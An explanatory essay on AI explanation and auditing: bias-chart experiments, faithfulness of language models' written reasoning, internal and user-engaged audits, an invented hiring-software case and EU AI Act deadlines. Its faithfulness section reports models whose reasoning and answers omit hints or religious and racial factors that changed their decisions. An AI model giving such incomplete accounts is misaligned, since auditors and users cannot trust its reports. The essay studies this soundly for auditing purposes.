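An experiment on parole decisions appears to offer the best evidence that explanations can make decisions fairer. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) asked 48 people to grant or refuse parole under three conditions, in varying order: on their own, with an AI's recommendation, and with both a recommendation and a chart of the AI's racial bias. The recommendations and charts were simulated. For each person, the researchers calculated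 the difference in accuracy between decisions about Black and white prisoners, regardless of which group was judged less accurately. The average difference was smallest when people saw the bias chart.

But participants made 8 decisions alone, 16 with the AI and 32 with the chart. The fewer decisions a person makes, the more their accuracy for two groups will differ by luck. The last column below gives the gap to expect from someone with no bias who is right 60 per cent of the time, which is about how accurate participants were in all three conditions.

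| Condition | Decisions per person | Measured racial gap | Gap expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 8 | 26.6 points | 27 points |
| With AI recommendation | 16 | 16.7 points | 19 points |
| With recommendation and bias chart | 32 | 11.1 points | 14 points |

Chance alone could therefore explain the whole improvement. Daish and colleagues report that a simulation before the study found no significant effect from the different numbers of decisions, which is hard to reconcile with this calculation. Giving everyone the same number of decisions in each condition would settle the question. The study's results on understanding do not have this problem. Participants correctly identified how biased the AI was 65 per cent of the time and which group it disadvantaged 60 per cent of the time. They misread the direction of the bias in two cases out of five, even after watching an introductory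 video, though the researchers describe the overall level of understanding as high.

Whether explanations help also depends on the task. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed earlier experiments and found that explanations reliably helped people detect deception but added little when they judged whether a text was positive or negative. The paper attributes the difference to how much an explanation adds to what people can work out on their own. By that reasoning, explanations should be most useful in an audit when they contain facts that users cannot observe, such as how the lender treats other applicants.

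People must also recognise that a fact matters. In *When more precision is worse* (2026), participants saw explanations of what an AI had relied on to interpret images. They did not seem to care whether it had used the background, even though doing so can make a system unreliable when the surroundings change.

### Language models' accounts of their own reasoning

A language model can write out its reasoning before it answers, which appears to explain the answer. Researchers call this explanation faithful if it reflects what influenced the answer. They can test this by asking the same question twice and adding a hint the second time, such as a remark that the user favours a particular answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint probably influenced it, and a faithful explanation should mention that.

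Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran this test on 12 open-weight models, using 498 multiple-choice questions and six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, the models acknowledged it between 39.7 and 89.9 per cent of the time. Earlier research, which Young cites, found rates of 25 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. The rate depended more on how developers trained a model than on its size. It also depended on the kind of hint, and models acknowledged only 53.9 per cent of the hints that appealed to the user's opinion.

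Where an auditor looks makes a large difference. A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the models' reasoning but only 28.6 per cent of their final answers. Young interprets this as the models suppressing what they had recognised. A simpler possibility is that final answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning. Either way, a user who reads only the answer will usually not learn about the hint.

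These percentages depend on how the cases are classified. Young notes that three methods applied to the same 10,276 cases produced rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Other researchers test faithfulness by altering the written reasoning and checking whether the answer changes. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that training a model to do better on one such measure may not improve its results on another. A developer's claim that its model has become more faithful therefore means little unless the developer names the test.

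Multiple-choice questions with planted hints also differ from the decisions that most audits examine. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, tested seven language models on hiring, loan and university admissions decisions. An AI model suggested factors that might affect decisions and wrote two versions of each application that differed in one factor. The researchers then looked for factors that consistently shifted decisions in one direction but that the tested model cited in no more than 30 per cent of the cases where its decision changed.

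Arcuschin and colleagues found several biases, by which they mean consistent effects that may or may not be unfair. In hiring, some models were about 3 to 5 percentage points more likely to recommend interviewing women, or people with names associated with Black Americans, usually without citing gender or race as a reason. In many other cases, the models cited the factor that had made the difference, so their reasoning had some value as evidence.

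In the loan test, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants 3.7 percentage points more often when a sentence in the application identified them as members of a minority religion. Its explanations cited religion in 12.4 per cent of the cases where the decision changed. This figure may understate how faithful the explanations are. If the model's decisions vary from run to run, some would have changed anyway, and the explanations were right not to cite religion in those cases.

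One pair of applications shows why an auditor should not rely on the written reasoning alone. The applicants had identical finances, but the model refused one, citing the ratio of debt to income, and approved the other, saying that good credit outweighed the same ratio. Each explanation is plausible by itself, and neither mentions religion. An auditor would discover the difference only by submitting both applications and comparing the decisions.

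## Explanations for auditors and users in responsible AI programmes

A responsible AI programme consists of the staff, rules, documents and reviews a company uses to try to prevent harm from its AI systems. An auditor can test whether an explanation is true, but the programme's staff have to decide who receives it and what happens when a reader proves it wrong. *New Frontiers of Human-centered Explainable AI (HCXAI)* (Ehsan, Watkins et al., 2025) proposes connecting research on explanations with these programmes and with auditing.

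Human-centred research on explanation starts with who needs an explanation and what they need it for. In a paper announcing a workshop at CHI, a leading conference on how people use computers, Ehsan and colleagues argued that who opens the "black box" of an AI system matters at least as much as how they open it.

One of the workshop's four topics covered responsible AI practice, auditing and public policy. The others were public participation in explaining civic AI, false statements by language models, and problems specific to the Global South. In their abstract, the organisers call for connecting practice, auditing and policy, but they don't specify what an auditor should receive, how that should differ from what a user receives, or who must act when a user objects. They could reasonably leave these questions to participants, but a company has to answer them.

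### How an internal audit works

In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), most of whom worked at Google, set out how a company could audit its own product before launch. In their framework, a team of employees judges the product against the company's stated AI principles and can recommend abandoning it. The paper describes this process as "necessarily boring, slow, meticulous and methodical", unlike the usual development of AI.

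One invented example is a photo booth that takes a picture when it detects a smile. In the first stage, scoping, the auditors establish what the product is for and whom it could harm. In the second, mapping, they interview the people building it and start a list of possible failures, for example that the booth might not recognise the expressions of some autistic people or of people who don't usually smile for photographs. The auditors then collect documents about the model and its training data, and learn that more than three-quarters of the faces belong to people aged 45 or under.

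In the testing stage, auditors try to make the product fail and rank each risk by its likelihood and severity. Finally, in the reflection stage, auditors and engineers agree on remedies, such as training the model on more varied faces or leaving the automatic trigger off by default. In the other invented example, a tool for detecting child abuse, the same process might lead the company to cancel the project.

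Raji and colleagues want marginalised groups to take part in the ethical review during scoping, but they describe no channel for users' complaints. The table suggests where explanations and complaints could fit into the process.

| Stage | Use of explanations | Use of users' reports |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Decide which outputs people will need explained | Learn what harms similar products have caused |
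| Mapping | Ask engineers why they chose each input | Add failures that staff did not foresee |
| Collecting documents | Keep sample explanations with the description of the model | Keep past complaints and the company's replies |
| Testing | Compare explanations with the model's behaviour | Turn reported cases into tests |
| Reflection | Correct misleading explanations | Tell people what the audit found |

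Before launch, the reports would have to come from a trial, an earlier version or a similar product. After launch, a new report could reopen the audit at the testing stage.

Raji and colleagues acknowledge that internal auditors share the company's interests, and warn that an audit can become "reputation management". They also leave open how close to equal a model's performance must be across groups before the company can launch it.

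### Explanation methods for auditors

In *Explainable AI for EU AI Act compliance audits*, Damen, Wiersma and two colleagues compare 11 methods that an internal auditor could use. They expect internal auditors to need outside expertise of the kind consultancies sell, and all four work for the consultancy Protiviti.

Some of the methods explain one decision and others describe a whole model. LIME explains one decision by slightly changing a person's details many times, recording how the model's prediction changes, and fitting a simple formula to the results. In the article's example, a model predicts that a loan has an 82 per cent chance of going bad, and LIME attributes this mainly to the applicant's youth and low current account balance. A rejected applicant needs this kind of explanation, but an auditor also needs to know whether the model counts youth against applicants in general.

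Damen and colleagues rate counterfactual explanations as low in clarity, although the EU's Court of Justice has suggested that similar information might satisfy a person's right to an explanation. The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because Damen and colleagues judge clarity partly by how easy a chart is to read, and a counterfactual explanation can be given in one plain sentence instead.

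They also warn that different methods can give different explanations of the same model, that LIME's results vary randomly, and that developers can present explanations in ways that hide bias. An auditor should therefore generate some explanations independently instead of relying on the company's own.

Auditors also need figures on the model's performance, as the article's loan example unintentionally shows. The model classified 148 of 200 test loans correctly, or 74 per cent. According to the published table, 165 of the loans were good, so calling every loan good would have been right 82.5 per cent of the time. The table may have its rows and columns swapped, since 30 per cent of the loans in the original dataset were bad. In that case, calling every loan good would have been right 70.5 per cent of the time, slightly less often than the model.

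Damen and colleagues recommend a feedback loop through which users can report malfunctions. By "users" they mean staff at the organisation that operates the system, so a rejected applicant would not necessarily be able to use it.

### Why companies struggle to act on users' reports

*Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (Deng, Shen and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 12 practitioners at nine companies who had all involved users in testing AI products. The practitioners wanted to find problems their own teams had missed. One explained that nobody on the development team spoke the language their product handled. Five also cited users' comments to persuade colleagues that a problem was worth fixing.

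All 12 practitioners had difficulty recruiting the people they wanted, and six relied heavily on personal networks or previous users. One American company with few Asian employees struggled to find people in Japan and Korea who could judge its labels for the sea between the two countries. Every practitioner's company paid its user auditors, but open-ended exploration is hard to price. One team considered paying for good feedback but dropped the idea because it could not define "good".

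Seven of the 12 practitioners found it hard to turn reports into action. In ordinary crowd work, a company can discard the answers of someone who disagrees with everyone else, but in an audit that person may be the only one with the experience to recognise a harm. Yet all 12 said they needed clear figures to convince managers and colleagues. When one practitioner could offer only "a complex story", a product manager called it "distracting and counterproductive".

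Six worried about publicity. One team had watched users search for the worst output they could get and post it on social media without reporting it to the company. Eight said companies would favour some users' reports over others, such as a large research institute's over those of one person at a community college. Data scientists wanted large-scale evidence before they would approve research with a marginalised community, but the company had no such evidence because it had never treated that community as users.

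The practitioners all worked in the United States and cared about the subject, so companies in general may do less. The interviews also suggest that explanations can improve users' reports. When one team explained the reasons behind its recommendation system's design, users began asking whether they wanted recommendations made that way at all.

To build trust, Deng and colleagues propose borrowing a rule from security research. Under that rule, a person who finds a flaw keeps it private for a fixed period while the company repairs it, and may publish it if the company misses the deadline.

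### Documents that shift responsibility

Publishing more information does not by itself oblige a company to act on it. For *Do Responsible AI Artifacts Advance Stakeholder Goals?*, Kawakami, Wilkinson and Chouldechova (2024) interviewed 19 legal and civil-society experts about the documents technology companies publish on their AI systems. The experts feared that companies were using these documents to shift responsibility to end users, a term the researchers use for both the people who operate a system and the people it affects. The researchers did not interview end users.

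One expert read a Microsoft document, called a Transparency Note, to mean that readers were responsible for making smart choices. The passage refers to choices that "system owners" can make, so it may be meant more for organisations that buy the software. It is still of little help to a rejected applicant, who cannot choose the settings and may never see the document.

The experts also suspected companies of publishing documents about their best models and withholding those about riskier ones. A company's lawyers may not want the company to record a possible harm, because the record could later prove that it knew about the harm. One expert called transparency the least controversial thing to ask for and doubted that disclosure alone would make companies fix anything.

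Kawakami and colleagues did the research at Microsoft, and some people refused to take part because a technology company had funded it. Those who took part may therefore have been more sympathetic to the industry than their peers, which makes their criticism more striking. Their criticism also applies to explanations, because a company that gives every applicant a reason and then waits for applicants to find its mistakes has made them responsible for checking its work.

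### One record for an applicant, a group and an auditor

The following invented case shows a design that would leave most of that work with the company. An employer uses software to choose whom to interview for warehouse supervisor jobs. The software gives 8 points for each year of relevant experience and 10 for a safety certificate, and deducts 1 point for each month of the applicant's longest recent gap between jobs. The employer interviews everyone who scores at least 50.

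Ines has seven years' experience and the certificate, but the software records an 18-month gap. Her score is 56 + 10 − 18 = 48, so the employer rejects her and writes:

> Your application scored 48, and the cutoff for an interview was 50. You lost 18 points for a gap between jobs from March 2024 to August 2025. We would have invited you if the gap had been 16 months or less. If these dates are wrong, you can send us the correct ones and a recruiter will reconsider your application.

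This gives Ines a reason, a counterfactual explanation and a fact she can contest. She spent the first 12 of those 18 months on parental leave from a job she still held, so the real gap was six months. Her correct score is 60, and the employer invites her.

The software saves a record when it makes each decision, and different people receive different parts of it.

| Recipient | Information | Use |
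|---|---|---|
| Ines | The main reason, the fact behind it and the change that would have altered the result | Correct a mistake |
| Applicants who pool their records | Job, date, software version, inputs, score, cutoff and result, in the same format for everyone | Look for a pattern |
| Auditor | Every applicant's record and original application, the points for each input, recruiters' changes and the letters sent | Measure the pattern and check the explanations |

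Applicants can download their records and share them with a union or non-profit organisation. The Eticas Foundation's *Community-led AI Audits* describes a similar step, in which members of a community volunteer data about their interactions with a system. A common format would avoid the work that Binns and colleagues had to do to match Uber drivers' payments to trips.

### From a complaint to a formal test

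Suppose 40 applicants pool their records and find that the software counted parental leave as a gap for nine of the 12 who had taken it. This would show that Ines's case was not unique, but nine out of 12 would not be a reliable estimate of how often this happens, because the applicants volunteered.

Under the employer's published rule, parental leave does not count as a gap. The design requires a formal test if even one record contradicts a published rule. The employer can't wait for a certain number of complaints, because a rare problem might never produce that many.

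An internal auditor takes 200 past applications and makes two versions of each. In one version the applicant worked for a 12-month period, and in the other they spent it on parental leave from the same job. The two versions should get the same score. In 150 pairs the software counts the leave as a gap, and in 30 of those the lost points turn an invitation into a rejection.

The auditor then checks all 5,000 applications from the past year. Of the 240 people who had taken parental leave, the employer wrongly rejected 36, including 27 women. A routine bias audit would not have detected this, because the employer had invited 800 of 2,000 women and 1,300 of 3,000 men, for an impact ratio of 0.92. The applicants found the fault, but the auditor needed the full records to count the people affected.

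The employer corrects the software, and the auditor repeats the test on the new version. The employer also contacts all 36 people, whether or not they complained, and offers them an interview for the next vacancy if it has filled the original one. The applicants who sent the report receive a summary of the test, its results and the correction. If the auditor had found no fault, the applicants would still receive the figures and the method so that they could challenge them. They may publish their own findings if the employer has not replied within 90 days, as Deng and colleagues suggest.

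### Trade secrets, gaming and privacy

Ines's letter gives the points only for the deciding factor, because a competitor could work out the whole rule from a letter that listed the points for every input. This is weak protection for such a simple rule. A competitor who knew that the software just adds up points could usually calculate the other two weights from two applicants' records. A complex model would be much harder to reconstruct. An employer would also struggle to justify keeping three weights secret from the people it rejects, and under EU data protection law a company's trade secret claim does not automatically prevail.

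Applicants could also use the information to cheat. Someone who learns that employment gaps lower their score might change the dates of an old job to hide one. The employer can limit this by releasing the detailed records only after the vacancy closes and by checking dates before making an offer. Some changes in behaviour are welcome, however, such as earning the safety certificate, which makes an applicant better qualified.

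Pooling records creates a privacy risk, because work histories can identify people and gaps in them may be due to illness. The organisation holding the records could replace exact dates with lengths of time and avoid publishing results for very small groups. But this would make rare problems harder for outsiders to find.

The auditor may not know applicants' sex or race either. For privacy or legal reasons, all 12 practitioners in Deng and colleagues' study had trouble obtaining some demographic information. The paired test of parental leave avoids this problem because the auditor changes only the work history. The count of 27 women does require data on sex, which the employer should store where recruiters cannot see it.

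### Cost and control

*EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) cites a European Commission estimate that complying with the Act adds between €23,850 and €40,400 to the cost of certain high-risk systems. This gives a rough scale for the design above, though the estimate was not made for it. The higher figure is about €8 per application if there are 5,000 applications, but €404 per applicant for a firm with 100 applicants, so small employers would need a software vendor to build the records once for many customers.

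Answering disputes would take recruiters little time. The employer in the example rejected 2,900 people. If 5 per cent of them challenged a fact and each challenge took a recruiter 20 minutes, the total would be about 48 hours a year.

The employer's control is harder to deal with than cost. The employer decides which reason to emphasise, writes the rule that a complaint must contradict, employs the auditor and keeps the records. It could publish a rule so vague that nothing contradicts it. An outside body could hold a copy of each record from the day of the decision, which would expose later alterations. An external auditor could also rescore a random sample of applications and compare the results with the letters. But the employer would have to agree to these arrangements, or the law would have to require them.

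The letter also invites Ines to correct a date but not to question the rule. Another applicant may have a real 18-month gap because he was caring for his father, and may think it should not count against him. A practitioner in Deng and colleagues' study raised a broader version of this problem, asking what happens if users believe a product "shouldn't even exist". The reply form therefore needs space for objections to the rule, and whoever reads them needs the authority to change the rule.

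### What the EU AI Act requires

As of December 2026, the EU's AI Act does not require an employer to adopt most of this design. Article 50, in force since August 2, requires companies to tell people when they are interacting with an AI system, unless this is obvious, and to label certain AI-generated content. As Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) points out, these duties apply whether or not a system is high-risk. A company would have to tell Ines if a chatbot interviewed her, but Article 50 does not entitle her to know why software rejected her.

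The rules for high-risk systems would help her more, but they do not apply yet. In July 2026 the European Union adopted an amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, that postponed the main rules for several sensitive uses from August 2026 to December 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) includes employment systems among these uses. The rules were delayed partly because technical standards were lacking. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, notes that the standards bodies had missed two deadlines and published only one of the required standards.

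| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Tell people they are interacting with AI (Article 50) | August 2, 2026 |
| Label AI-generated content (Article 50) | August 2, 2026, or December 2, 2026 for generators already on the market |
| Give employers the information they need to interpret a hiring system's output (Article 13) | December 2, 2027 |
| Tell applicants that a high-risk system is involved in a decision about them (Article 26) | December 2, 2027 |
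| Explain an individual decision on request (Article 86) | Unclear |

When a decision significantly affects people and they believe it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights, Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives them a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role and the decision's main elements. The right applies from August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*, and the amendment did not explicitly postpone it.

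But the right applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems are among those the EU postponed. The amended Act also exempts high-risk systems put on the market before the new date unless their design changes significantly afterwards, though those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. An applicant rejected by a private employer in December 2026 therefore probably cannot rely on Article 86. An applicant rejected in 2028 may not be able to either, if the employer is still using the same software without significant design changes.

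Where Article 86 applies, a recruiter's involvement does not necessarily remove the right to an explanation, because the article covers decisions an employer makes on the basis of an AI system's output. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, human involvement also does not stop a system from being high-risk under draft Commission guidelines. New York's rule is narrower, because an employer can avoid it by giving the software's score no more weight than other criteria.

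For now, Ines's best option in the EU is a subject access request under the GDPR. Applicants who want to pool their records will still need these requests after Article 86 takes effect, because its right to an explanation does not include a right to the data in a common format.
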